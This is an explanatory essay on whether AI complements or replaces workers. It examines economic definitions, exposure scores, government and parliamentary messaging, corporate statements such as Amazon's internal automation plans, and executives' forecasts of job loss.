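# Does AI Complement Workers or Replace Them? What Institutions Say and What the Evidence Shows

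## What it means to say that AI complements or replaces workers

Economists, governments and employers have long argued about whether new machines make workers more valuable or replace them, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. A common official answer is that AI will complement workers, not replace them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gave a careful version of that answer in an August 2023 study of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The ILO reasoned that most jobs are only partly open to automation and are thus "more likely to be complemented rather than substituted by ...", as quoted in DW's *AI more likely to help workers than take their jobs* (2023).

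A translator could take the quoted sentence to mean that their own job is safe, that there will be as many translators as before, or that translators who lose out will find other work. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. "Complemented" might mean only that software will help with the work, or it might mean that employers will want more people to do it. The sentence also includes no date and no assumption about how much better AI will get.

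### Complements and substitutes

In economics, one input complements another if demand for the second rises when the first becomes cheaper or better, and substitutes for it if demand for the second falls. So AI complements labor if better AI raises demand for workers, which can show up as more jobs or higher pay.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) has a handy example, an occupation that produces reports from two inputs, software and analysts' hours. A standard way to write this is

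Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the number of reports, A is software, H is analysts' hours and α is the weight on software. The parameter ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. The paper compares ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5, so the two are hard to swap) with ρ = 0.8 (σ = 5, so they are easy to swap).

Suppose software and analysts' time have equal weight, and ten units of each produce ten reports. If the software becomes twice as good, A rises from 10 to 20. If clients still want ten reports, the firm needs only about 6.7 hours of analysts' time when the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, and about 1.8 when they are easy to substitute, so analysts lose hours in both cases. To keep all ten hours busy, orders have to rise by a third when substitution is hard and by nearly half when it is easy.

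This matters because economists often label AI a complement or a substitute based on σ alone, without considering client demand. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, calls AI and labor "gross complements" when σ is below one and "gross substitutes" when it is above one. By that definition, AI complements the analysts with σ = 0.5, but they still lose a third of their hours if orders stay the same. There is also no settled value of σ for AI. The paper cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing, but that estimate is for traditional capital.

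### Task, worker, occupation, economy

The claim can hold at one of these levels and fail at the next.

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Institutions and studies of AI usage call it augmentation when AI helps a person do the task. Most jobs have room for both. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models AI as a substitute for people in producing work and a complement to them in checking it, on the ground that a firm cannot get more reliable output just by generating more and checking less. A statistician who combines producing and checking may estimate an elasticity of substitution below one and conclude that AI complements labor, even though AI is taking over the producing.

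*The Business of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 Harvard Business Review article by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, describes salespeople at Udacity, an online education company, who answered customers in a chat room. Some were much better at it than others. Udacity's cofounder Sebastian Thrun and a graduate student, Zayd Enam, trained a model on the chat logs to suggest the replies that successful salespeople tended to give. The salespeople still handled the conversations, but they became 54% more effective and could serve twice as many customers at a time. Brynjolfsson and McAfee present this as a case of AI complementing people, and it did complement each individual salesperson.

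The effect on salespeople as an occupation depends on how much the number of inquiries grows. Suppose a company has 100 salespeople who each handle ten chats at once, and the new tool lets each handle twenty (the numbers are invented). If the number of inquiries does not change, 50 people can do the work. If faster service brings in 40% more inquiries, the company needs 70. All 100 jobs remain only if inquiries double. With 70 people, everyone who stays is better at the job and quite possibly better paid, but employment in the occupation has fallen by 30%. The company can get there without firing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

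Whether lower prices raise sales enough to preserve jobs depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which the same AI workers enter under different elasticities. Human unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, although AI does about a third of the work in every case. In the low-elasticity runs, more jobs were lost because firms didn't hire (13.0 per run) than because they laid people off (8.6). The simulation is not a forecast for any country, but it shows how little we can learn about jobs from knowing what AI can do.

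There are hints of the same split in real data. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports productivity gains from AI of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, and a 20 to 50% fall in demand on online freelance markets for skills that AI can easily substitute for, such as writing and translation. These figures come from different studies of different people, so the workers who gained output may not be the ones who lost clients, but they do show that a trial cannot settle the question of employment. The review also points out that a tool that gives more people access to expert skills can expand employment in an occupation while lowering its wages.

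AI can shrink an occupation and still complement labor across the whole economy. Salespeople who leave the chat room may find work elsewhere, because cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things and because new kinds of tasks appear. Total employment can also hold steady while one group does badly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of US payrolls, describes roughly this pattern for young workers.

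### Two meanings of "augment"

In growth theory, "augment" has a technical sense that differs from the everyday one. Labor-augmenting technical change is technology that has the same effect on output as multiplying the number of workers. If output depends on capital K and on B × L, where L is the number of workers and B is the state of technology, then doubling B lets 100 workers produce as much as 200 would have with the same capital.

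In the textbook growth model, this benefits the 100 workers because wages rise along with productivity. But that model assumes full employment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that labor-augmenting progress can reduce employment when capital and labor are strong complements and firms cannot easily expand. For example, if a factory has 100 machines that each need one operator, and each operator becomes able to do the work of two, the factory needs only 50 operators.

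Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technological change into five types: labor-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-leveling and new task-creating. They conclude that only new task-creating technologies, and not labor-augmenting ones, are "unambiguously pro-worker".

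The Stanford payroll team ran into this ambiguity. Their data on how people use AI come partly from the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic compiles from requests to its model, Claude. The index labels each use "automative" or "augmentative", and early versions of the study used these labels. In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues switched to "automation" and "complementary usage" because augmentation already had a formal meaning in growth theory and complementarity directly names the economic relationship they were studying.

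The change removes one confusion but invites another, because the underlying data are still labels on conversations. They record whether someone handed Claude a task or worked through it with Claude, and don't measure demand for workers. The Stanford team compares the labels with employment and finds the declines among young workers mainly where AI use is automating. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) scored occupations by each of Anthropic's two labels separately and found similar results for unemployment risk. "Complementary usage" therefore describes a way of using AI, and employment figures are needed to judge whether AI complements workers in the economist's sense.

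*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, with six conditions for "genuine" augmentation: a lasting net gain after accounting for time spent checking and repairing AI output, meaningful human control, clear accountability, continued learning, open career paths, and a sense of purpose in the job. The paper applies these conditions to Singapore, where more firms reported redesigning roles because of AI (18.9%) than cutting headcount (6.2%). Wu and colleagues consider this incomplete evidence of augmentation because the surveys don't capture the extra checking work or the effects on how juniors learn.

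### What an exposure score measures

Much of the discussion about AI and jobs rests on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human raters and GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each task, they judged whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. The researchers combined the results by occupation and found that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

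Eloundou and colleagues say they measured potential impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Their rule considers whether AI can halve the time a task takes, which could let a worker do twice as much or let an employer get the same work done with half the workers. The Udacity salespeople would score as highly exposed whether the company went on to employ 50 of them or 150. The same limit applies to the ILO's newer index, which Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, summarizes as finding about 25% of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure and 3.3% in the top category. The 25% doesn't measure how many jobs AI will threaten or improve.

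The scores are unreliable even as measures of what AI can do. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a replication that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models as judges, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares older and newer measures and finds that they disagree on whether low-paid or high-paid workers are more exposed. The scores also leave out what workers want. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that anyone evaluating an AI system must separately establish whether it changes a condition that workers want changed.

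The same ILO brief warns against reading the measures as predictions of job displacement or productivity gains. This warning counts against the ILO's 2023 sentence, which uses "thus" to infer likely complementarity from partial exposure. Partial exposure is some reason to think that a job will not disappear entirely, but not that it will employ as many people as before.

### Description, forecast, demand

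People use nearly the same words to make different kinds of statement. "AI complements workers" describes the present, and can be checked against payrolls, vacancies and wages at whichever level the speaker has in mind. "AI will complement workers" is a forecast. Today's payrolls cannot confirm it, because the outcome depends on how capable AI becomes, how fast firms adopt it and how customers respond, so it needs a date and a set of conditions. The ILO's 2023 sentence is a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for a finding about the present.

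"AI should complement workers" is a demand, so data cannot show it to be true or false. Nicodemos Damianou, Cyprus's deputy minister for research, innovation and digital policy, made a demand of this kind in September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI should serve people, not replace them, says Cypriot deputy minister* (2026). He also warned that people might misuse the technology or make the wrong decisions about deploying it, which is consistent with making a demand, since nobody would need to ask for AI to complement workers if it were certain to do so. A demand should be judged by whether the speaker can act on it through a law, a budget or a contract. An employer who says "we will use AI to support our staff" is making a promise, which should be judged by what the employer does afterwards.

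One document can contain more than one of these. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the White House plan, pledges a "worker-first AI agenda" and, a few paragraphs later, recommends funding retraining for people whom AI displaces.

### Where the phrases came from

The language of augmentation predates current AI. The engineer Douglas Engelbart published a research program called *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. The later term "augmented intelligence" kept the initials AI but implied that the technology would assist people, and the American Medical Association adopted a policy under that name in 2018.

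The saying that you will be replaced by someone who uses the technology seems to have been used early on in schools. In Education Week (2008), Sheryl Nussbaum Beach thought it unlikely that computers would replace teachers, but thought that teachers who used technology more effectively could. A World Bank blog post makes the same point about teachers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee applied it to business in 2017, closing their article with the prediction that AI would not replace managers over the next decade, but that "managers who use AI will replace those who don't". (Brynjolfsson is also an author of the Stanford payroll study.) The best-known version is the economist Richard Baldwin's, from the World Economic Forum's 2023 Growth Summit: "AI won't take your job, it's somebody using AI that will take your job". Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024)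 attributes it to Baldwin and discusses whether it is true.

Some say that AI won't take your job, but somebody using AI will. That may well be true of competition between two workers, but it is weak reassurance about jobs, because the person using AI may take your colleague's job as well as yours. In the chat room example, all 50 remaining salespeople would use AI.

The line also assumes that AI needs somebody to use it. That would not hold under transformative automation, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work, so that new tasks for people no longer reliably replace the lost ones. A salesperson who loses a job to ordinary automation can look for work that machines do not do. Under transformative automation there is much less of that work, and the rest of the economy no longer makes up for the losses in each occupation. Some AI companies aim to build general systems that do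 more on their own. Daron Acemoglu called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI" in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. The ILO's 2023 forecast relied mainly on GPT-4's scoring of which tasks AI could do. Officials who repeat the forecast now should say whether they mean it to cover this more general kind of AI.

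## What governments tell the public about AI and jobs

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote in the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's national AI strategy of July 2025, that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". They did not say when this would happen or how capable they expected AI to become. Their two footnotes cite an executive order and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, but no research on employment.

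Later pages of the plan treat the question as open. They direct federal statistical agencies to analyze job creation, displacement and wages, and the Labor Department to set up a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". These steps are sensible if the government doesn't know whether AI will replace people, but they are harder to reconcile with a flat statement that it won't.

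Labor Department officials have been a little more careful. In November 2025, Keith Sonderling, who was then deputy secretary of labor and has been secretary since October 2026, wrote in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that the greatest workforce challenge from AI "will likely not be job loss" but the speed of change. He too cited no evidence for this forecast, though he added that nobody can be sure how AI's capabilities will evolve. He expected the research hub to open in January, but in June the department was still preparing to launch it, according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026).

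While still deputy secretary, Sonderling told a Washington technology conference that AI would change job descriptions and augment human labor more than it would eliminate positions, MeriTalk reported. He also said that if AI does displace workers, "that's back on the Department of Labor". Keeping that promise depends on training programs and budgets.

In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which AI makes much human labor obsolete, unemployment spreads and consumer spending collapses. Stocks fell the next day. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the scenario as science fiction and said it contradicted basic economics, according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report*. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports his reasoning that either AI raises production, and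 with it income and spending, or it fails to deliver. This is a decent reply to the predicted collapse in spending, since whatever firms produce becomes income for somebody. But total income can rise while wages and employment fall, if most of the gain goes to the owners of the software.

The other economist, Kevin Hassett, directs the National Economic Council. In May 2026 he told CNBC that current data contain no sign of anyone losing a job because of AI, according to *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs* (Lee, 2026). His claim is about the present, so it can at least be checked, but "anyone" is too strong. Headline employment figures do not record why a person lost a job, and they miss people whom firms never hired. National totals can also hide losses in one group, such as the young workers in the Stanford payroll study.

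The Department of Labor (2026) published a statement from Sonderling on each monthly jobs report from June to November 2026. He credited tax cuts, domestic investment and the president's leadership for the good news, and in October he pointed to unemployment of 4.1%. He did not mention AI in any of the six statements (or "super intelligence", the term in his official biography). The department forecasts that AI will help workers, but in these statements it did not cite the good jobs figures as evidence that AI is already helping them.

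The Council of Economic Advisers was more concerned under the Biden administration. In its 2024 annual report, the council estimated that about one in ten US workers were at risk of disruption from AI and judged workers with less education and lower incomes especially exposed, according to International Employment Lawyer.

### Other governments

*AI needs to 'work in support of humans'* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo called for AI to support humans, rather than forecasting its effects, and said that Singapore's approach puts people at the center of adopting the technology. Singapore's government is better placed than most to act on this demand because AI adoption is central to its economic and workforce strategy. That also gives it a stake in people accepting AI.

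The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which the G20 Research Group (2026) had archived by early September 2026, includes an unconditional expectation that AI will create high-quality jobs. It also says that AI can create opportunities for workers "with effective policies" and calls it potentially "a powerful tool for augmentation". It ends with a pledge to help ensure that workers share widely in the benefits. The claim that depends on effective policies is very hard to prove wrong, because if jobs disappeared, the losses could be blamed on governments not adopting such policies.

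Members of governing parties in other countries have taken different positions on AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, paraphrase examples from parliamentary debates. In 2025, a British Labour speaker acknowledged that AI will displace workers and emphasized skills, support through the transition and free AI training. The same year, a Canadian Liberal connected public investment in AI with future high-value jobs, which is closer to the White House view. In 2026, a member of the Australian Labor Party linked AI to risks for employment or creative work and called for tighter limits.

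European Union member states also differ on AI. Cyprus's deputy minister, like Teo, called for AI to serve people. In the German parliament, Green and left-wing members pressed for rights to information, explanation and human oversight when employers use algorithms to manage staff. In Chueri and Törnberg's comparison of countries, debate in Spain, Belgium and Italy leans toward presenting AI as a threat, while debate in Germany leans strongly toward presenting it as an opportunity.

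### The Senate minority report

The most prominent official warning in the United States came from the opposition. On October 6, 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a Senate HELP Committee minority report on what they call "artificial labor". They estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years, more than half of the total.

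The staff got this number by giving ChatGPT the federal government's catalog of job descriptions and asking it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned the method near the top, though not in the headline. The largest predicted loss is 3.3 million fast food and counter workers, or 89% of them. ChatGPT also predicted that AI and automation would replace 83% of customer service representatives, 64% of accountants, 54% of software developers, 47% of heavy truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

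These percentages are effectively exposure scores. The staff describe no step for getting from tasks that machines could do to jobs that companies would cut, so they don't account for customers buying more when prices fall or firms keeping workers for the remaining tasks. Another model might also have produced a very different total, since the results of the models that Lund and colleagues compared varied widely.

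The staff may also have counted some workers twice. The table lists 1,574,601 home health aides replaced, or 40% of the occupation, and 973,098 personal care aides, or 25%. These figures imply about 3.9 million workers in each occupation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one combined total of roughly that size for both. A double count would change the overall figure by only one or two percent, but it would suggest that nobody checked the table closely.

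The staff included caveats that the White House sentence lacks. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis has all the limitations of ChatGPT, and that it describes one possible future in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The 100 million figure is therefore a conditional forecast with a weak but disclosed method, while the Action Plan gives its forecast without conditions or a method.

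The staff are less careful with some of the report's other evidence. They cite Walmart, which cut 70,000 jobs over five years while its revenue grew by $150 billion, as a sign that companies are starting to replace workers. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, and the staff do not show that AI caused the cuts. They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Sonderling has said that workers would not fear being replaced by AI if they understood the basics of the technology, but Amodei presumably understands them and still warned of large job losses.

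The staff also make an argument that does not depend on ChatGPT. They point out that retraining a laid-off factory worker as a programmer is no help if AI does the programming too. Workers would face this problem under transformative automation. The staff and the White House disagree largely about whether AI will get that far, which can't be determined from a list of today's occupations.

Like the Action Plan, the Senate staff report treats the outcome as dependent on policy. It proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, worker seats on corporate boards and a requirement that large companies distribute at least 20% of their stock to workers. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further and announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers.

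### What legislators in 33 countries say

A few quotations don't show how common each message is. To study this, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg, two political scientists in Amsterdam, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries range from the United States, Japan and Germany to Kenya, India and Brazil. The researchers needed official records that identify each speech and speaker, so the countries are not a random sample.

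The researchers first used search terms in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to classify each speech in its original language by whether it connected AI to work. This left 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by discussing wages or job losses.

The model also labeled what each speaker thought AI meant for work (a threat, an opportunity or both) and what the speaker wanted done about it. The possible responses were regulation and restriction, enablement and investment, training, and compensation. A speech could receive up to two labels of each type. The researchers did not tell the model the speaker's party or whether that party was in government.

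To compare party families, they estimated a statistical model of the form

logit(p) = α + δ(year) + γ(party family) + u(country) + v(party)

Here p is the probability that a speech contains a given label, such as "threat", and logit(p) is the logarithm of the corresponding odds. The γ term is the difference between party families. The other terms allow for the year, for countries where debate is generally gloomier, and for parties whose members repeat themselves.

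The share of parliamentary speeches about AI and work roughly tripled between 2023 and early 2026, from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Over that period, speeches about AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

Parties raise AI and jobs about equally often but describe the subject very differently. Among radical-left speeches with a clear view, roughly nine in ten present AI as a threat to work, and fewer than one in three mention an opportunity. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right speeches mention an opportunity 80 to 86% of the time and a threat about a third of the time. Greens lean toward threat, and social democrats mention both about equally. Radical-right speakers talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, which is surprising because earlier research linked exposure to automation with support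 for radical-right parties.

Members of governing parties are somewhat more likely than opposition members to call AI an opportunity and to favor enabling it, after allowing for party family, country and year. Opposition members are more inclined to call it a threat and to favor regulation. Chueri and Törnberg treat this gap as less important than ideology and caution that it does not show how entering office affects a party. Comparing the same party's speeches before and after it won power would be a closer test, and the period they study includes the British Labour Party's move into government in 2024.

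The responses that speakers proposed are lopsided:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Topics within each response |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%), adoption support and public-sector capacity (31.3%), AI infrastructure (17.2%), help for small firms (12.4%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%), safeguards against displacement (27.2%), regulation compatible with innovation (23.7%), algorithmic management and human oversight (13.0%) |
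| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%), AI talent and research (28.9%), schools and future skills (25.5%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%), shorter working time (36.0%) |

By these figures, safeguards against displacement, which include unemployment insurance, redistribution and basic income, make up only about 6% of what speakers proposed. Reskilling employees makes up about 9%. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to organize politics around them. If so, legislators will turn to compensation only after the losses are visible, which would be late if the losses came quickly.

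The model's labels are fairly reliable. The model agreed with the lead human coder about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches. Its F1 scores, which count both missed and wrongly assigned labels and equal 1 when there are no errors, were 0.89 for threat and opportunity and 0.88 for responses. When a second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8%. The labels are good enough for comparing party families, where the differences are very large, but less reliable for small differences, such as the one between government and opposition. The labeling is also not fully blind, even with the party's name hidden, because a speech often reveals its speaker's politics.

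Even accurate labels don't show what share of legislators believe that AI complements workers. "Opportunity" covers national competitiveness and productivity as well as augmentation, and a speaker can favor AI for growth while expecting it to eliminate jobs. "Threat" includes concern about falling behind in the AI economy, which makes up 14.8% of threat talk and is usually a reason to adopt AI faster. No labeling method can show whether the speakers were right, whether they meant what they said, or whether their governments did anything afterwards.

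### Why governments might prefer the complement message

Officials say AI complements workers partly because they want people to use it. In the Action Plan, the White House blames slow adoption partly on distrust and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Sonderling complained that fearful headlines discourage adoption. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026) describes the Labor Department's February 2026 AI literacy framework as part of a wider campaign to boost AI use. The complement claim may still be true, but wanting adoption gives officials a reason to repeat it whether or not they have checked it.

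Competition between countries adds to the pressure. The Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance". CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarizes a January 2026 report by the Council of Economic Advisers, which argues that AI will probably widen the gaps between national economies, with the United States gaining most. A government that believes this will see delay as harmful. Legislators seem to think similarly, since competitiveness and innovation are the largest topic in opportunity speeches, at 37.8%.

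Officials also have reason to avoid alarming the public. Yared was answering questions after the stock market fell, and Sonderling called reducing workplace fear a central goal of AI literacy. Political allies worry about voters too. The Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development* reports that a think tank close to the White House announced a $10 million project on AI policies to support workers, amid growing public concern about jobs and energy costs.

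It is also quite possible that officials believe what they say. US unemployment was low in 2026, and someone who looked only at national totals could honestly conclude that AI had not done much harm. The parliamentary study fits this reading, because conservative and liberal parties mostly describe AI as an opportunity, and being in government makes them only modestly more positive. Sincerity explains some statements better than others, though. Hassett was describing existing data, but the Action Plan made a prediction even as it ordered the research. Low unemployment in 2026 can't show what more capable AI will do later.

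## What companies tell workers, investors and researchers

Employers decide how they use AI, while governments can mostly only predict it, so employers' statements should be better evidence. But companies have reason to adjust what they say to their audience, since staff want to know whether they will keep their jobs and shareholders want to know whether profits will rise. Executives have less reason to distort their answers to economists' anonymous surveys, which affect neither morale nor the share price.

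Microsoft sells its AI assistant under the name Copilot, which suggests a human pilot who stays in charge. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, told an audience at Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools", according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. The name and the remark are compatible, because an assistant can make each worker faster and still let an employer manage with fewer workers. But a worker who knew only the product name and an investor who heard only the remark would expect very different things.

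### Job advertisements and posts on X

Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, tried to measure how employers describe AI to the people they want to hire. They gathered English-language job postings from 2018 to 2025 and kept 157,552 of them after cleaning the data. They also chose phrases by hand to stand for augmentation (such as "assist" and "decision support") and for automation (such as "replace" and "autonomous"). A language model converted each posting and each group of phrases into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the researchers could calculate how similar they were. They then took the difference:

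framing index = similarity to augmentation phrases − similarity to automation phrases

A hypothetical posting that scored 0.30 on augmentation and 0.22 on automation would have an index of 0.08, which counts as augmentation language. On average, postings stayed closer to the augmentation phrases throughout the period. The index peaked in 2021, fell over the next two years and partly recovered by 2025.

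Popa and colleagues conclude that employers present AI as a way to make people more productive rather than replace them. Their method can't show that, because they scored the full text of every posting, whether or not it mentioned AI, and plenty of ads for nurses or shop staff ask them to "assist" someone. Their sources also varied from year to year. One is a 2019 sample of general US jobs and another consists of business analyst jobs from 2024, so the index could change because the mix of jobs changed. The index peaked in 2021, a year for which they had less data than usual.

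A bigger problem is that employers only advertise jobs that they still want people to do. A company that replaces its data-entry clerks with software stops advertising for clerks, so even a perfect measure of the language in job ads would miss the workers whom AI had replaced.

Companies also compete with their critics for public attention. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared posts by ten technology leaders and AI enthusiasts, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, with posts by ten journalists, critics and worker advocates. The first group drew about three times as much engagement on average in a sample of 96 posts, and about four times as much in a sample of 763 posts, some of which Bose found by keyword.

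Bose argues that the gap remains after adjusting for audience size, but the adjustment divides engagement by the logarithm of the number of followers, which reduces a ninefold difference in followers to about 16%. Per follower, the critics get roughly three times as much engagement. Bose also repeated the test on Reddit and found no gap. Technology leaders probably reach more people on X because more people follow them.

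### Earnings calls

Listed companies hold quarterly calls in which executives describe their results and answer analysts' questions. For *AI and Productivity* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis collected about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 US companies, covering 2000 to 2025. They pulled out every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. They then used a small language model to classify each passage by whether it concerned the company's productivity, whether it involved AI, and whether it referred to the past, present or future. This left about 911,000 sentences.

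Before ChatGPT, almost none of the sentences about productivity mentioned AI. By the end of 2025, about 15% did. Roughly 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. The AI sentences were also more likely to describe productivity as rising (95% against 75%). A broad measure of US productivity grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

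So investors mostly hear forecasts, as the public does from governments. Some companies do invest in line with their forecasts. Aakash Kalyani, one of the St. Louis economists, and Huiyu Li found in related work, which the St. Louis economists cite, that companies with a positive view of AI had increased investment much faster than other listed companies by 2025. Much of that growth came from the largest technology firms, though, many of which sell AI to others.

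The economists did not record what executives said about headcount. An executive who promises higher productivity could mean that the company will sell more or that it will employ fewer people. Investors could profit either way, but employees would care a great deal which one the executive meant.

Some companies say explicitly that they plan to reduce their workforce through automation or AI. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut 20 to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that the company intends to do this through automation and that the insurer Allstate also plans a smaller workforce as part of an AI efficiency program.

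### Amazon's automation plans

Amazon has the best-documented gap between a company's public and internal language. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal strategy papers from the company's robotics team. Heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* summarizes the Times report. It says the team was working to automate 75% of Amazon's operations, which would let the company avoid hiring 160,000 people within two years and more than 600,000 by 2033, while selling twice as many products. Automation would save about 30 cents per item and $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027.

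The 600,000 figure refers to people Amazon would otherwise have hired, although heise online's headline makes it sound as if robots would replace that many current employees. Amazon could reach the figure without dismissing anyone, so a manager could honestly tell today's warehouse workers that their jobs were safe, even though someone who applied in 2032 would find fewer vacancies. The robots would still be substitutes for labor, unless they were also the reason sales had doubled.

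According to the Times, the papers also show that Amazon expected a backlash and considered taking part in community projects to improve its image. It considered replacing the words "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", short for collaborative robot.

Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokeswoman, told The Verge that the documents reflected the opinion of a single team and did not represent the company's hiring strategy, now or in the future. She said Amazon was hiring across the country and planned to fill 250,000 positions for the holiday season. Amazon also denied that it had told employees to avoid certain words or that its community projects were related to automation.

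The point about a single team is fair, because a team that builds robots has a strong incentive to promise large savings, and companies abandon many plans. The holiday hiring is a much weaker reply, since we can infer very little from seasonal jobs in 2025 about how many warehouse workers Amazon will want in 2033. The denial about vocabulary is also narrower than it looks, because planners can propose wording without anyone ordering employees to use it.

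*How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) uses Amazon as its main example of augmentation-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing for presenting a plan to automate work as collaboration between people and machines. In one of the public statements it cites, Tye Brady, Amazon's chief technologist, described robots as designed to "amplify what our employees can do". Fox and Shorey contrast such statements with Amazon's internal plan, in which machines would take as many tasks as possible and people would handle exceptions and breakdowns.

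Fox and Shorey also explain how the word "cobot" changed meaning. Engineers at Northwestern University developed cobots in the 1990s as devices that gave assembly workers mechanical help while leaving them in control. In January 2000 the Wall Street Journal defined a cobot as a robot designed to help workers "instead of replacing them". Many machines now sold as cobots need people to watch them and clear jams. In the 1960s the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already described systems like this, in which "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped".

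The charge holds only if Amazon both plans to automate the work and describes the result as collaboration. Amazon's public statements make the description easy to show. The evidence for the plan comes from documents that Amazon says are not its strategy, and Fox and Shorey rely on the Times for their contents. Their own field research on waste workers supports their wider claim that employers often use the language of partnership for machines that add to people's workload.

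Under one proposal, companies should call a machine a cobot only if it measurably benefits workers, such as through a slower pace, more autonomy or better safety. Outsiders could check this, which is an improvement on arguing over slogans. But a machine could pass every part of that test in a warehouse that employed half as many people as before, so a company would also need to report its hiring plans.

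Daron Acemoglu told the Times that no other company has as strong an incentive to automate as Amazon, and that other companies will copy Amazon once it finds a profitable way to do it. If Amazon meets its goals, he said, it will become a "net job destroyer".

### AI executives revise their forecasts

AI developers also have to reassure the public, but for several years some of their leaders talked instead about eliminating jobs. Altman said in 2015 that "my job is to help people destroy jobs". In 2023 he told The Atlantic that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", and accused others in the field of pretending that AI was "only going to be a supplement". Gizmodo collected these remarks and compared them with what the same people were saying by mid-2026.

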